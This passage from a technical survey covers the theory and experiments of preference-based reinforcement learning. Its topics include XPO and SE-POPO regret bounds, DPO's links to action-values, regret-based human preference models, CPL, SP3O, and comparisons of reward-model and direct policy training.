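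The regret proof follows from the same identity. Let u_π(τ) = β·log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ)) − r(τ) be the gap between the return that π implies and the true one. The objective J_β(π) is the average of −u_π over responses from π itself. For the optimal policy, u is the same for every response to a prompt, so its average can be taken over reference responses instead. The shortfall of π is then

J_β(π*) − J_β(π) = (E_π[u_π] − E_ref[u_π]) + β·E_ref[log π(τ) − log π*(τ)].

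The first bracket is the error in the implied difference in return between a response from π and one from the reference policy, the kind of pair that XPO has labelled. The second bracket is the quantity that the added term pushes down. Since the optimal policy is one of the candidates, the policy that XPO picks cannot have a much worse combined score than the optimal policy on the data so far. A new policy could still produce responses unlike all earlier ones, and a good fit to the existing data is little evidence of accuracy on those responses. Coverability limits how often that can happen.

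### Assumptions and guarantee

XPO requires policy realizability, which means that the policy class Π contains the optimal KL-regularised policy. By the identity, this is equivalent to Π representing the correct reward differences, or the correct action-values up to a shift, so XPO needs no separate assumption about a reward or action-value class. It also does not need completeness, because deterministic transitions leave no noise in the Bellman errors to subtract. XPO further assumes that |log(π(τ)/π_ref(τ))| is at most V_max/β for every policy in the class and every response. A designer can measure and limit this ratio.

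Let R_max be the largest possible return and C_cov the coverability of whole responses. After T rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, the best policy found falls short of the optimum in J_β by at most of order

(V_max + R_max)·e^(2R_max)·√(C_cov·log(|Π|T/δ)·log²T / T).

The bound has no factor of exp(1/β), so β can shrink as T grows until the penalty has little effect, and the result then also applies to ordinary return. In the two-action example, C_cov is at most 2, no matter how rarely the reference policy picks action a. Guarantees for learners that explore only by sampling from their current policy depend instead on a coefficient that measures how well π_ref covers good responses, which can be as large as exp(V_max/β).

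The weak point of the bound is the factor e^(2R_max), which is roughly the square of the link constant κ with R_max in place of the horizon. The proof uses the slope of the logistic curve at twice the true range because a candidate may imply return differences larger than the real ones. Solving the bound for the number of rounds T squares the factor again. If the best response to a prompt beats the worst 99% of the time, R_max is at least 4.6 and T contains a factor of about 96 million.

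The bound is also uninformative for real networks because the policy class is so large. Counting every setting of 8 billion 16-bit weights gives log |Π| of about 89 billion. A finer measure of complexity might be much smaller, but this theorem can't be used to calculate how many labels a language model needs.

XPO is easier to compute than earlier optimistic algorithms because its objective is differentiable, so ordinary gradient training applies. The theorem still assumes an exact minimiser, however, and the objective is not convex, even when log-probabilities are linear in known features. Xie and colleagues expect the optimisation to become harder as β falls. Cen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues proposed similar bonuses at about the same time in 2024. According to the XPO paper, Cen and colleagues proved a guarantee only for linear one-step problems, with an exponential dependence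 on the regularisation parameter, and Zhang and colleagues proved none.

### Random transitions and coverage of whole responses

Random transitions break the KL-regularised identity for the same reason as the unregularised one: the log ratio leaves out the effect of luck on the return. The problem is visible in the original derivation of DPO, which treats a trajectory as a single action and multiplies its probability by exp(r(τ)/β). In a conversation, a trajectory also contains the user's replies, and a policy cannot make the user more likely to give a helpful reply to the same message, as this reweighting would require.

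Within a single response, transitions are deterministic because each token simply extends the text. *From r to Q* lists multi-turn dialogue and agents as possible applications of its theory, but in those settings the identity holds only if the model's own actions fully determine the replies of users and tools. Otherwise, two conversations in which the model wrote the same words get the same score, even if one user thanked the model and the other gave up.

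The guarantee also depends on the coverability of trajectories rather than single state–action pairs, because a label constrains only the sum of Bellman errors along a response. In the earlier problem with ten left-or-right choices, an even mixture of left and right covers each step with a coefficient of 2, but covering every sequence requires a coefficient of 1,024.

Xie and colleagues expect trajectory coverability to be necessary for algorithms based on the DPO loss, but they do not prove it. It cannot be necessary in every problem. A more general version of their theorem replaces C_cov with a measure that also takes the structure of the class into account. For a table of states and actions with per-step rewards, that measure is at most of order H times the number of states times the number of actions, which is 200 for the ten choices if the state records only how many the learner has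 made. Trajectory coverability matters when the class is so flexible that the steps of one response give little information about another. In the token-level MDP, the trajectory and state–action coefficients are equal because the last state–action pair already identifies the whole response.

### The XPO experiment

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on Llama-3-8B-Flow-SFT, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it for three iterations, each with a large batch of prompts, and used a preference model instead of people to label the responses. They compared the result with a baseline trained by the same procedure without the added term, and with a model from earlier work that used DPO with four times as many generated responses. The evaluation used AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which measure chat quality with an automatic judge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

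| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.08 | 9.4 | 73.46 |
| Iterative DPO | 27.33 | 24.9 | 72.93 |
| XPO | 29.35 | 27.2 | 75.97 |
| DPO with four times the responses | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.62 |

XPO finished about 2 points ahead of DPO on both chat benchmarks, though it had trailed on both after the first iteration. According to the paper, win rates can differ by 3 to 4 points between training runs with different random seeds, so this gap could be due to chance. On each of four reasoning benchmarks in the appendix, the final XPO model scored 0.3 to 2.1 points lower than the final DPO model.

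The experiment also departs from the algorithm in the theorem. Both responses came from the current policy, although according to the paper this can stop the learner from exploring when β is small. The weight α of the added term was 10⁻⁵ in the first iteration, half that in the second and zero in the third. β was 0.1, which is outside the range where the proposition about online DPO applies. The results show that the term is easy to add and does no obvious harm to chat quality, but they are weak evidence that optimism reduces the number of labels needed.

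### Removing the exponential dependence on the reward range

SE-POPO, the algorithm of Chen, Chen and colleagues that periodically replaces its opponent, avoids the exponential dependence on R_max, partly because it uses a different bonus. XPO's bonus favours candidates that imply a high return, whereas SE-POPO's favours candidates under which the learner's policy would often beat the current opponent. A win probability cannot exceed 1, and labels measure it directly, so this part of the analysis does not divide by the slope of the logistic curve. Against a fixed opponent, the lost win probability over T rounds is of order √(d·T·log|R|), plus a term for the KL penalty, where d is the number of features in the preference model and |R| is the size of the reward class.

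The algorithm still has to convert win probabilities into rewards. Chen, Chen and colleagues prove that if a response leads the opponent's by at most 1 in reward, its shortfall from the best response is at most 20·R_max times its shortfall in win probability. This is of no use against a weak opponent, which every decent response beats almost every time. But even then, the learner finds a policy that beats the opponent well over half the time, and such a policy must be better than it by some constant amount of reward. That policy becomes the next opponent. After about R_max replacements the opponent is good enough for the conversion to work, and the total number of samples is of order

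d·R_max⁷·log|R| / ε².

For R_max = 4.6, the seventh power of R_max is about 43,000, while the factor in the XPO bound is 96 million. Neither figure includes the other constants.

The theorem assumes that the reward class contains the true reward and that preference probabilities are linear in d known features. Linear probabilities are a stronger condition than linear rewards, since the logistic function of a linear reward difference is not linear. For logistic preferences with linear rewards, the 2022 bound of Chen, Zhong and colleagues on the corresponding dimension contains a factor of κ², which is exponential in the reward range. So some of the dependence on reward range that the theorem removes could reappear in d. The SE-POPO paper extends its result to a more general complexity measure, but the size of that measure could also depend on the reward range.

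The two papers disagree most directly on the choice of opponent. XPO needs a fixed comparison policy for its proof and uses π_ref, the weak opponent that SE-POPO soon replaces. In an ablation by Chen, Chen and colleagues with iterative DPO, the final policy beat the starting model 91.2% of the time when both responses came from the current policy, and 89.4% when one came from the reference policy. In the same table, however, the average reward is lower for the first design (−2.63) than for the second (−0.02). These two rewards were probably swapped, because they contradict the paper's discussion and the main results give −0.02 for ordinary iterative DPO.

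The main comparison used three iterations and an 8-billion-parameter model, much like the XPO experiment. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO scored 36.1, XPO 38.2 and SE-POPO 40.1. This order matches the theory, and XPO's 2-point lead over DPO matches the earlier result. The differences were much smaller when the reward model that supplied the training labels also judged the test answers. On prompts like those in training, the win rates were 72.4% for DPO, 73.0% for XPO and 73.3% for SE-POPO. The paper argues that using the same judge in training and evaluation is more realistic, so its claim of a large margin over the baselines on all benchmarks is hard to accept.

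Both exploration bonuses also made answers about 4% longer. Chen, Chen and colleagues explain that the bonuses lower the probability of sampled responses, which encourages the model to write more. Their full bonus has a second term that should counteract this, but they dropped it because computing it requires fresh samples from the model during training, which was too slow. They later found that the guarantee still essentially holds, because dropping the term changes the bonus by at most β/2 times a KL divergence.

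*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a line of research that optimises preference regret to avoid the exponential factor.

### Learning action-values explicitly

A designer could also train a language model to output action-values f(s, a) and fit them to preferences by the inverse Bellman formula. For single responses with the KL penalty, this gives nothing new. The return that f implies is

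Σ [f(sₕ, aₕ) − V^f(sₕ₊₁)] = V^f(s₁) + β·log(π_f(τ)/π_ref(τ)).

The first term on the right cancels between responses to the same prompt, so the likelihood of the labels is exactly the DPO likelihood of π_f. The explicit learner and DPO differ only in how they parameterise the same function. DPO also avoids the alternating updates that Hejna and Sadigh needed for their robot controllers, because the soft value has a closed form and normalising the token probabilities already accounts for it.

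Explicit values could help in conversations and tool use, where the learner has to subtract the expected soft value over possible replies. The log ratio of the policy does not contain this expectation, so the learner would need a model of the replies or several sampled replies to the same message to estimate it. Explicit values also allow learning from numerical rewards one step at a time, without waiting for a comparison of complete responses.

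Some methods for language models learn action-values explicitly from rewards. *Q-SFT* (2024) recasts Q-learning as supervised fine-tuning for multi-turn tasks such as dialogue and control. According to the paper, value learning usually requires adding newly initialised output layers to a pretrained model because it differs so much from next-token prediction. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) studies a simpler design, in which the logits themselves approximate the action-values. The model must find a path through a graph, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for each move between unconnected nodes. A program can check both conditions at every step, whereas a person comparing two finished responses gives no feedback on individual steps.

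## When people judge decisions instead of outcomes

The guarantees so far assume that labels depend on returns, so a lucky trajectory tends to be preferred to an unlucky one even when both contain the same choices. But people may judge the choices themselves, as when someone still considers a lottery ticket a bad purchase after it wins.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, turned this idea into a preference model. They define the regret of a trajectory as the value its actions gave up compared with the best available ones, which is minus the sum of its advantages. The model keeps the logistic curve but replaces returns with these sums:

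P(τ¹ preferred to τ⁰) = σ(Σ A*(τ¹) − Σ A*(τ⁰)).

In the two-step example, the best trajectories through y and z contain no mistakes, so all their advantages are zero. A judge of decisions prefers either one half the time, while a judge of returns prefers the lucky one, through y, 73% of the time. The unlucky trajectory through z and the one that ends with the bad action b both return 0.2, so a judge of returns is indifferent between them. A judge of decisions prefers the one through z 62% of the time, because b has an advantage of −0.5.

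When two complete trajectories start in the same state, judging them by return and judging them by summed advantage can differ only because of luck. A trajectory's return equals V*(s₁) plus the summed advantages plus the luck at each step, where luck is the reward plus the value of the next state, minus the action-value. Luck averages zero under any policy, so a policy's expected summed advantage is its expected return minus the best possible expected return, and the same policy is optimal under both kinds of label. With deterministic transitions luck is always zero, so the two judgments agree about complete responses to the same prompt. They can still disagree about segments cut from longer episodes, because the reward within a segment omits the value of the state where it ends.

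### Which class fits the labels

If labels depend on decisions, a learner with an action-value class can compute the label probabilities without a transition model. A candidate f gives action a the advantage fₕ(s, a) − max over a′ of fₕ(s, a′). The learner sums these advantages over the recorded steps and applies σ to the total. The telescoping sum, which gave wrong predictions for random transitions when labels depended on returns, is correct here because it equals the summed advantages plus a term that depends only on the first state. The class must contain Q*, or Q* shifted by a function of the state, but it need not be complete.

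Judging decisions also fixes the earlier case in which L always returns 1 and R returns 10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. R returns 2 on average, so someone judging decisions prefers it to L 73% of the time, whatever R returned. The best fit makes f(R) larger than f(L) by 1, so the greedy policy picks R.

When people judge decisions, a reward function is harder to fit than an action-value function, because the learner has to solve the decision problem for each candidate reward to find the advantages it implies. Knox and colleagues approximate this step for linear rewards. They fix a set of policies in advance and compute the expected total of each reward feature under each policy. They then estimate a state's value under a new candidate as the highest value that any policy in the set achieves from that state.

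Labels based on decisions can also be more informative than labels based on returns. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. Someone who compares returns without error ranks winning above the safe action and the safe action above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11, so the labels are the same even though the risky action is better on average only when the prize is 11. Someone who compares decisions without error always prefers the safe action when the prize is 9 and the risky one when it is 11. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based labels on all segments of a fixed length determine the set of optimal policies, whether or not the labeller makes errors.

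### The human study

Knox and colleagues tested the model on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants learned a game in which a delivery van moves over a 10-by-10 grid. The reward is 50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the episode. Each move has a reward of −1 or −2, depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The instructions expressed these rewards in dollars. Participants played several episodes before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 preferences from 50 participants remained.

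Each model's reward scale was fitted to some of the answers, and the model then predicted the held-out ones. The average loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the observed answer) was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the model based on rewards within the segment and 0.57 for the regret model. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57%. The regret model therefore predicted best, but it left much of people's behaviour unexplained.

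Policies learned from the labels showed a similar pattern. With subsets of about 18 to 91 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often than the reward-based model did, but with 181 or more, both always did. The researchers had added a second batch of comparisons solely to help the reward-based model, because without that batch it had produced policies worse than random moves.

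However, every move in the game had only one possible result, so the study could not test how people treat luck. With deterministic transitions, the regret of a segment is the value of its first state minus both the rewards in the segment and the value of its last state. The data show that people care about where a segment starts and ends, but someone who judges outcomes and looks ahead would also care about this. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they judge.

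### Treating an advantage as a reward

Many systems fit a per-step function g by assuming that its sum over a segment predicts the label, and then treat g as a reward. If people label segments by judging the decisions in them, g approximates the optimal advantage function A* instead. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues worked out the consequences in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023).

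If g equals A* exactly, mistaking it for a reward does not change which policies are optimal. The largest advantage in every state is zero, so the best possible return under this reward is zero, and only a policy that always takes an optimal action achieves it. This reward is the result of potential shaping with Φ = V*, so the immediate reward already identifies the best action. In simulated grids, an ordinary learning algorithm needed less experience with a learned advantage as its reward than with the true reward. Planning is still unnecessary, since acting greedily on g gives the same policy.

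Treating g as a reward can do serious harm when g has estimation errors and episodes vary in length. Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for each move until it reaches its goal. A step towards the goal has an advantage of 0, and a step away has an advantage of −2 because the robot must also walk back. If g is too high by 1.5 everywhere, a step away scores −0.5 and the step back scores 1.5, for a total of 1. A planner that treats g as a reward will therefore repeat this loop forever. The greedy policy still walks to the goal, because adding a constant to g does not change which action scores highest.

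Knox and colleagues predicted that an agent planning with g would avoid ending the episode if any loop had a positive total, and would try to end it if all loops had negative totals. They compared planning with greedy action in 1,080 runs on small grids. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs, and the better method was the one they had predicted in 73 of those. A partial remedy is to extend segments past the end of an episode with steps that earn zero, so that some comparisons are between moving and having finished. This brought the largest value of g in each state closer to zero, though not all the way.

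The same analysis suggests that the scores used to train language models can be interpreted as advantages rather than rewards. Many chat systems learn a score for a single reply and then maximise it without considering later turns. That is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because the benefits of a good reply may come later in the conversation. If raters already take those later effects into account, the score is an advantage and maximising it one reply at a time is correct. The code is identical in both cases, so the success of these systems does not show which interpretation is right.

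### Contrastive preference learning

An advantage function must satisfy a constraint in every state, which is difficult to enforce on a large network. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL), avoid this problem by fitting the policy directly. In a decision problem with an entropy bonus of weight α, the link between log-probabilities and action-values becomes

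A*(s, a) = α·log π*(a|s).

Any policy's probabilities sum to 1, so every candidate policy satisfies the constraint automatically. Putting the log-probabilities into the regret model gives the loss

−Σ log σ(α·Σ₊ γᵗ log π(a|s) − α·Σ₋ γᵗ log π(a|s)),

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ run over the steps of the preferred and rejected segments and γ is the discount factor.

The CPL loss equals the DPO loss when γ = 1, the segments have equal length and the reference policy is uniform. CPL derives it by assuming that labels follow advantages, whereas DPO assumes that they follow returns and also needs deterministic transitions and a shared prompt. Both losses score a conversation only by the model's words, which is right for a rater who judges the model's messages but not for one who judges how the conversation turned out.

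Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy from unlimited labels, provided the labels follow the advantages of the problem with the entropy bonus, which differ slightly from ordinary advantages. If two actions in a state are equally good, each has probability 1/2 and an advantage of −0.69α, although neither is a mistake. Ten such states lower a segment's score by 6.9α before discounting, so the model predicts that people will prefer segments in which only one action was good at each step. The effect is small when α is small.

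With limited data, many policies fit the labels equally well, including some that assign high probability to actions absent from the data. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected segment's term by a number λ below 1. Raising the probability of all recorded actions then lowers the loss, which keeps the policy close to the data.

The 2023 experiments with CPL used six simulated robot-arm tasks. The labels came from an expert policy's estimated advantages, so they followed the model that CPL assumes. When the policy observed the simulator's state and each segment appeared in one comparison, CPL did better than earlier methods on five of the six tasks. With camera images and equally few comparisons, it performed about as well as a baseline that learned a reward model and then applied offline reinforcement learning. CPL trained about 1.6 times as fast as this baseline and had 2.1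 million parameters, compared with the baseline's 9.6 million.

A smaller test used 100 or 500 human preferences on each of four locomotion datasets. CPL scored higher than the same kind of baseline on three of them, including 109 against 89 on a hopping dataset. On the fourth, a walking dataset, it scored 48 against 72. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the walking labels may not follow regret, because a single person produced them using rules planned in advance. The test also relied on an extra model that predicted preferences between whole segments to supply many more labels, so it does not isolate the effect of the regret assumption.

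### Comparing two actions in one state

A designer can ask about decisions directly by showing a person one state and two possible actions. Zhan and colleagues assume that the person prefers a¹ to a⁰ with probability

Φ(Qₕ*(s, a¹) − Qₕ*(s, a⁰)).

The state's value cancels, so the difference in advantages gives the same probability. The algorithm fits a function from an advantage class at each step by maximum likelihood and returns the greedy policy. It uses no transition model, planning or pessimism. Each label also concerns the action-values at a single step. Feng and Fu needed this kind of information for their proof but could not get it from trajectory comparisons.

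The data only need to cover individual decisions. They must include the states the best policy visits and its actions there, and the second action in each pair must range over all the alternatives. In the problem with ten left-or-right choices, if the state records only the step number and fair coins pick both actions, the coverage coefficient is at most 2 instead of 1,024. A flat link curve also does less harm, because the harm depends on the size of the advantages instead of whole returns. If no action is worse than the best by more than 1, the advantages of any two actions differ by at most 1 and κ is about 5, compared with about 22,000 for ten-step returns.

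The guarantee requires the class to contain A* and its members to be bounded. It also assumes that the best policy seldom reaches a state where another action is almost, but not quite, as good as the best one. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an algorithm for a learner without a ready-made dataset. The algorithm first collects exploratory trajectories, then requests labels on pairs of actions and fits a linear advantage function.

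These savings come from relying on the labeller to know more. To compare two chess moves by Q*, a person must know how the game would continue under perfect play. A beginner can tell which of two finished games White won, but not which of two opening moves was better.

### Judging a segment by the policy on display

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, propose a preference model that does not require the person to know the optimal policy. The person values a segment of L steps at

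r(s₁, a₁) + … + γ^(L−2)·r(s_(L−1), a_(L−1)) + γ^(L−1)·(Q^ref(s_L, a_L) + ξ),

where Q^ref is the action-value of the policy that produced the segment and ξ is an error of at most ν in either direction. The person adds up what happened and then estimates how this policy would continue.

A segment's length determines how much luck affects its value. In the two-step example, with an optimal policy shown and no discounting or error, a one-step segment in which the policy takes R is worth 0.7, whatever happens next. A two-step segment through y is worth 1.2 and one through z is worth 0.2. So the model compares segments by action-value when they contain one step and by return when they contain the whole episode.

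SP3O learns from these labels without a reward model or a value network. For each pair of segments, it uses repeated labels to estimate the probability that one segment is preferred to the other, then inverts the logistic curve to get the difference in value. It then updates the policy with gradient steps that make the actions in higher-valued segments more likely, and clips large changes as PPO does.

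The main theorem justifies using segments in place of whole episodes. It relates the original problem to an artificial one in which episodes last L steps, start from states that the current policy visits, and end with a reward of Q^ref. At the current policy, the gradient of the expected return in the original problem is exactly 1/(1 − γ^L) times that in the artificial one, because both have the same action-values and discounted state visits. This also holds when transitions are random, but it does not guarantee that repeated gradient steps reach the best policy.

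A second result shows how the segment length affects accuracy. If people watch N steps in total, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error in estimating the policy's value in the artificial problem is at most

(1/(1 − γ))·√(L·log(2/δ)/N) + γ^(L−1)·ν.

Longer segments leave fewer independent examples but reduce the weight of the person's guess about the future. With γ = 0.99, going from 5 steps to 50 multiplies the formula's first term by about 3.2 and lowers its second from 0.96ν to 0.61ν. In a simulated running task, the best segment length grew with the number of steps watched, consistent with the formula.

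Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with online DPO and two other methods without reward models on three simulated locomotion tasks. At the longest horizon, SP3O beat all the competitors on every task with at least one of three segment lengths. The comparison matched SP3O and online DPO on the number of steps judged, but not on the number of labels. With episodes of 1,000 steps and segments of 50, SP3O uses 900 pairs per update while online DPO uses 45, and the simulated judge labelled every pair 50 times. The judge also had access to the rewards that followed each segment in the recording, which a person watching a clip would not have.

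In a language-model test, SP3O trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to write less toxic text. An automatic classifier compared individual sentences for SP3O and complete continuations for online DPO and P3O, an earlier policy-gradient method. SP3O achieved lower toxicity than online DPO at the same distance from the original model, and about the same toxicity as P3O. With longer continuations, SP3O learned faster and the other two methods learned more slowly. The classifier scored each sentence without estimating what would follow, so this test did not use the preference model in the theorem. Neither experiment used human labels, so neither provides evidence about how people judge.

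### Telling the accounts apart

The clearest test would use a game with known odds and pair a good decision that turned out badly with a worse decision that turned out well. If L returns 1 and R returns 2 on average, a person could compare L with an R that returned 0. Someone who judges returns would pick R 27% of the time, while someone who judges decisions would pick it 73% of the time. A second test could pair episodes with the same choices but different luck. Someone who judges decisions should pick each episode equally often, at any reward scale. Both tests need complete episodes with the same first state, because otherwise the value of a segment's last state could produce a similar pattern.

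People may also give luck partial weight. A researcher could multiply the luck term by a weight w and estimate w from the labels, where w = 0 for someone who judges decisions and w = 1 for someone who judges returns. At w = 0.5, people would prefer the lucky trajectory in the two-step example 62% of the time. Comparing the labels people give when asked "Which went better?" and "Which was better played?" would show how much the designer can control w.

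Treating labels that judge decisions as if they judged summed rewards does less damage than the reverse mistake. A learner that sums rewards and plans can still find the best policy from these labels, provided its function class contains A* and its episodes have a fixed length. The same is true of a learner that converts action-values into rewards with the inverse Bellman formula, since it then fits the action-values of a problem whose reward is A*. But the first learner has to plan and the second needs transition probabilities, and learning from these labels requires neither.

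If labels follow returns but the learner sums advantages and acts greedily, it can choose the wrong action no matter how much data it has. In the case above, where transitions are random, it picks L over R and earns 1 instead of 2. With short segments, the problem arises even when transitions are deterministic, because the fitted function is then the immediate reward. Suppose one action earns 0.5 and ends the episode, while another earns 0.2 and leads to a further reward of 1. From labels on single steps, the learner estimates that the first action is better by 0.3, although it is worse by 0.7.

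## Which class is simpler, and what happens when it omits the truth

Guarantees for reward models, action-value functions and policies all weaken as the function class grows, and almost all of them assume that the class contains the true function. A small class therefore helps only if it is still large enough to include that function. Whether the reward function or the action-value function needs the smaller class depends on the task.

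### Easy to check, hard to value

Suppose each prompt is a product of two different primes, and the response must be the smaller prime, written digit by digit. A correct response earns 1 and any other response earns 0. For the prompt 8,051, the correct response is 83, since 8,051 = 83 × 97. The optimal action-value Q* of the first digit is therefore 1 for the digit 8 and 0 for all others. Anyone who could compute Q* for every prompt could factor every such number by always writing the digit with value 1, so computing Q* is as hard as factoring. Nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer when the numbers have hundreds of digits. The reward function is simpler because a computer can check a proposed factor with one division, which is almost instant even for numbers that long.

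Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) call this difference a generation–verification gap in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They also point out that computing Q* from the reward is much harder than computing the reward from Q*. With known transitions, computing the reward from Q* takes one subtraction per step, and computing a policy from Q* takes a maximum or a softmax. Computing Q* from the reward requires solving the reinforcement learning problem.

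Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, point out that soft action-values also depend on the reference policy. In the factoring example with β = 0.1, the first digit 8 has a soft value of 0.77 if the reference policy picks the second digit uniformly, and 0.93 if it writes 3 after 8 half the time. The reward function is the same in both cases, but a policy trained with DPO has to fit different soft values.

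### Simple advantages, complicated rewards

Potential shaping gives examples in the other direction. Suppose a hiker walks from hut to hut for a fixed number of steps. Every hut has one marked exit, and taking any other exit costs 1. Each hut also charges a deposit on arrival and refunds it on departure, with no deposit at the start or the finish. If the deposits at 1,000 huts follow no pattern, the reward function needs a table of 1,000 numbers. Q* needs the same table, because a hiker in a hut is owed that hut's deposit. The advantage function needs only one number, because it is 0 for the marked exit and −1 for the others.

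However, when transitions are deterministic and both trajectories start in the same state, the smallest adequate reward class is never larger than the smallest adequate advantage class, because the advantage function is itself an adequate reward function. For example, if people compare complete hikes from the same start, the deposits cancel, and a reward of −1 for each unmarked exit predicts every label. The factoring example shows that the reward class can be far smaller.

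The deposits matter if people judge short clips by the money that changes hands in them. In that case, both a reward class and an action-value class must contain the table. A learner that sums advantages can do without the table only if people judge the hiker's decisions instead.

### How the number of features enters the bounds

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compared two-stage training, which fits a reward model and then optimises a policy, with DPO. In their main setting each response is a single action. Rewards are linear in d_R features, and the policy's log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, apart from normalisation. Both classes contain the truth, and the learner has n labelled comparisons. Leaving out factors for coverage and the flatness of the logistic curve, the statistical errors are of order

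√(d_R/n) for two-stage training and d_P/(βn) for DPO.

Both methods also lose some reward to the KL penalty, which keeps them away from the policy with the highest reward. This loss grows with β, so DPO cannot make its bound small by choosing a large β. The best compromise is β of order √(d_P/n), which gives DPO an error of the same order. With 100,000 comparisons, 10 reward features and 1,000 policy features, the error is about 0.01 for the method that learns a reward model and 0.1 for DPO.

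Nika and colleagues also compare the bounds at equal dimensions and conclude that DPO does better with very large samples and two-stage training with small ones. This difference cannot be real when the two methods use the same features and the policy class contains the reference policy, because both then fit the same logistic regression, and the optimal policy for the fitted reward is exactly the DPO policy. The two bounds therefore apply to the same policy, unless limits on the size of the coefficients make the fits differ. Shi, Song and colleagues likewise find no difference in sample complexity for linear one-step problems. The comparison is therefore informative only about the effect of d_R and d_P.

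Nika and colleagues extend their bounds to deterministic MDPs, using features of state–action visit frequencies in place of policy features. They expect the difference in dimension to be larger there, because a policy may need many parameters to reflect long-run values even when the reward has few. The factoring example makes this plausible, but it is not part of their theorem. They also analyze gradient descent and find that the bound on the remaining error is multiplied at each step by 1 − 1/n for the reward model and 1 − β/n for DPO, so at β = 0.1 DPO may need about ten times as many steps.

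### Why two-stage training often wins

If the reward and policy classes correspond exactly, planning with a learned reward model does not improve on DPO. Suppose the candidate rewards are exactly the scaled log ratios of the policies in the policy class. The reward that best fits the labels is then the scaled log ratio of the DPO policy, and the optimal policy for that reward is the DPO policy itself. Swamy and colleagues prove this for any number of labels and any coverage, though their version with a reference policy assumes that the policy class contains the best-fitting policy. They also argue from information theory that a reward model trained on the labels cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the labels do.

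Their experiments nonetheless favoured two stages. They trained Pythia language models to write summaries and used the DPO loss throughout, so a difference in optimiser could not explain the result. The one-stage version, offline DPO, fitted the comparisons directly. For the two-stage version, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned model with one extra layer. They then sampled 25 summaries per prompt and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage version won 10 to 12 percentage points more often, and this lead stayed roughly constant as they reduced the number of comparisons. Sampling, scoring and running DPO in this way also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels.

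Swamy and colleagues examined several explanations:

- Fresh samples might be valuable in themselves. But the labels on those samples came from a reward model trained on the old data, so they added no information about people's preferences.
- Offline DPO might fail to stay close to the reference policy. Both procedures used the same regulariser, however, and earlier studies had found that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO does not completely close the gap.
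- More samples might make the optimisation easier even if they are redundant. Nearly tripling the training set with additional prompts barely changed the win rate.
- Reward models might benefit more from varied data. The second round still helped when all the training summaries came from one policy and GPT-4o labelled them.
- Reward models might generalise better to unfamiliar responses. They did, but they were already more accurate on held-out comparisons like those in training, which this explanation leaves open.

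On those held-out comparisons, an ordinary reward model was more accurate than a sum of token log-probabilities, and adding the reference policy, as DPO does, lowered accuracy further. Swamy and colleagues also used the three models to pick the best of N summaries, and with enough samples the models ranked in the same order.

Swamy and colleagues offer the generation–verification gap as their explanation. Large networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when the class also contains complicated ones. If the true reward is simple, the first stage finds a simple reward model, and the second stage need only search policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches all policies. They prove that two-stage training is equivalent to fitting the labels within this smaller set of policies if the second stage loses nothing and the best policy's implied reward is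 simple.

Evidence on reward model size gives this some support. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summary about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. According to Shi, Song and colleagues, InstructGPT similarly combined a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

Swamy and colleagues then tried to remove the gap. When the model had to write summaries of only two words, the second round gained at most about 1 percentage point. The second round gained nothing when they replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. A function that computes this score has to store the human-written summaries, and a model that stored them could copy them, so checking a summary is no easier than writing one.

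Both results fit the explanation, but they could have other causes. Two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had no access to the human-written summaries, so it may have been too inaccurate to help. If the hypothesis is right, two-stage training should also lose its lead with unlimited data, but the experiments showed no sign of this. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the dataset was too small.

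There is also a theoretical reason for doubt, since a policy can correctly rank answers that it rarely generates. Suppose the reference policy in the factoring example picks digits uniformly. A new policy leaves the first digit alone, but after 8 it writes 3 with probability 0.99. The log ratio is 2.3 for the answer 83, −4.5 for other answers that start with 8, and 0 for the rest. The policy therefore ranks 83 above every wrong answer, although it still picks the first digit at random and so writes 83 only about 10% of the time. It would need to learn the first digit only to match the exact preference probabilities, which requires equal scores for all wrong answers. The difficulty of generation alone therefore cannot explain why DPO ranked held-out summaries less accurately. Shi, Song and colleagues cite concurrent work by Razin and colleagues on the learning dynamics.

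### Classes that omit the truth

Shi, Song and colleagues assume unlimited data and ask which method does better when a class lacks the true function. In their basic example, responses A and B earn the same reward, say 1, and a third response, C, earns 0. The reference policy is uniform, and the features of C lie halfway between those of A and B. A policy whose log-probabilities are linear in these features gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^x, e^(−x) and 1, for some number x, so it cannot make C rare while keeping A and B equally likely.

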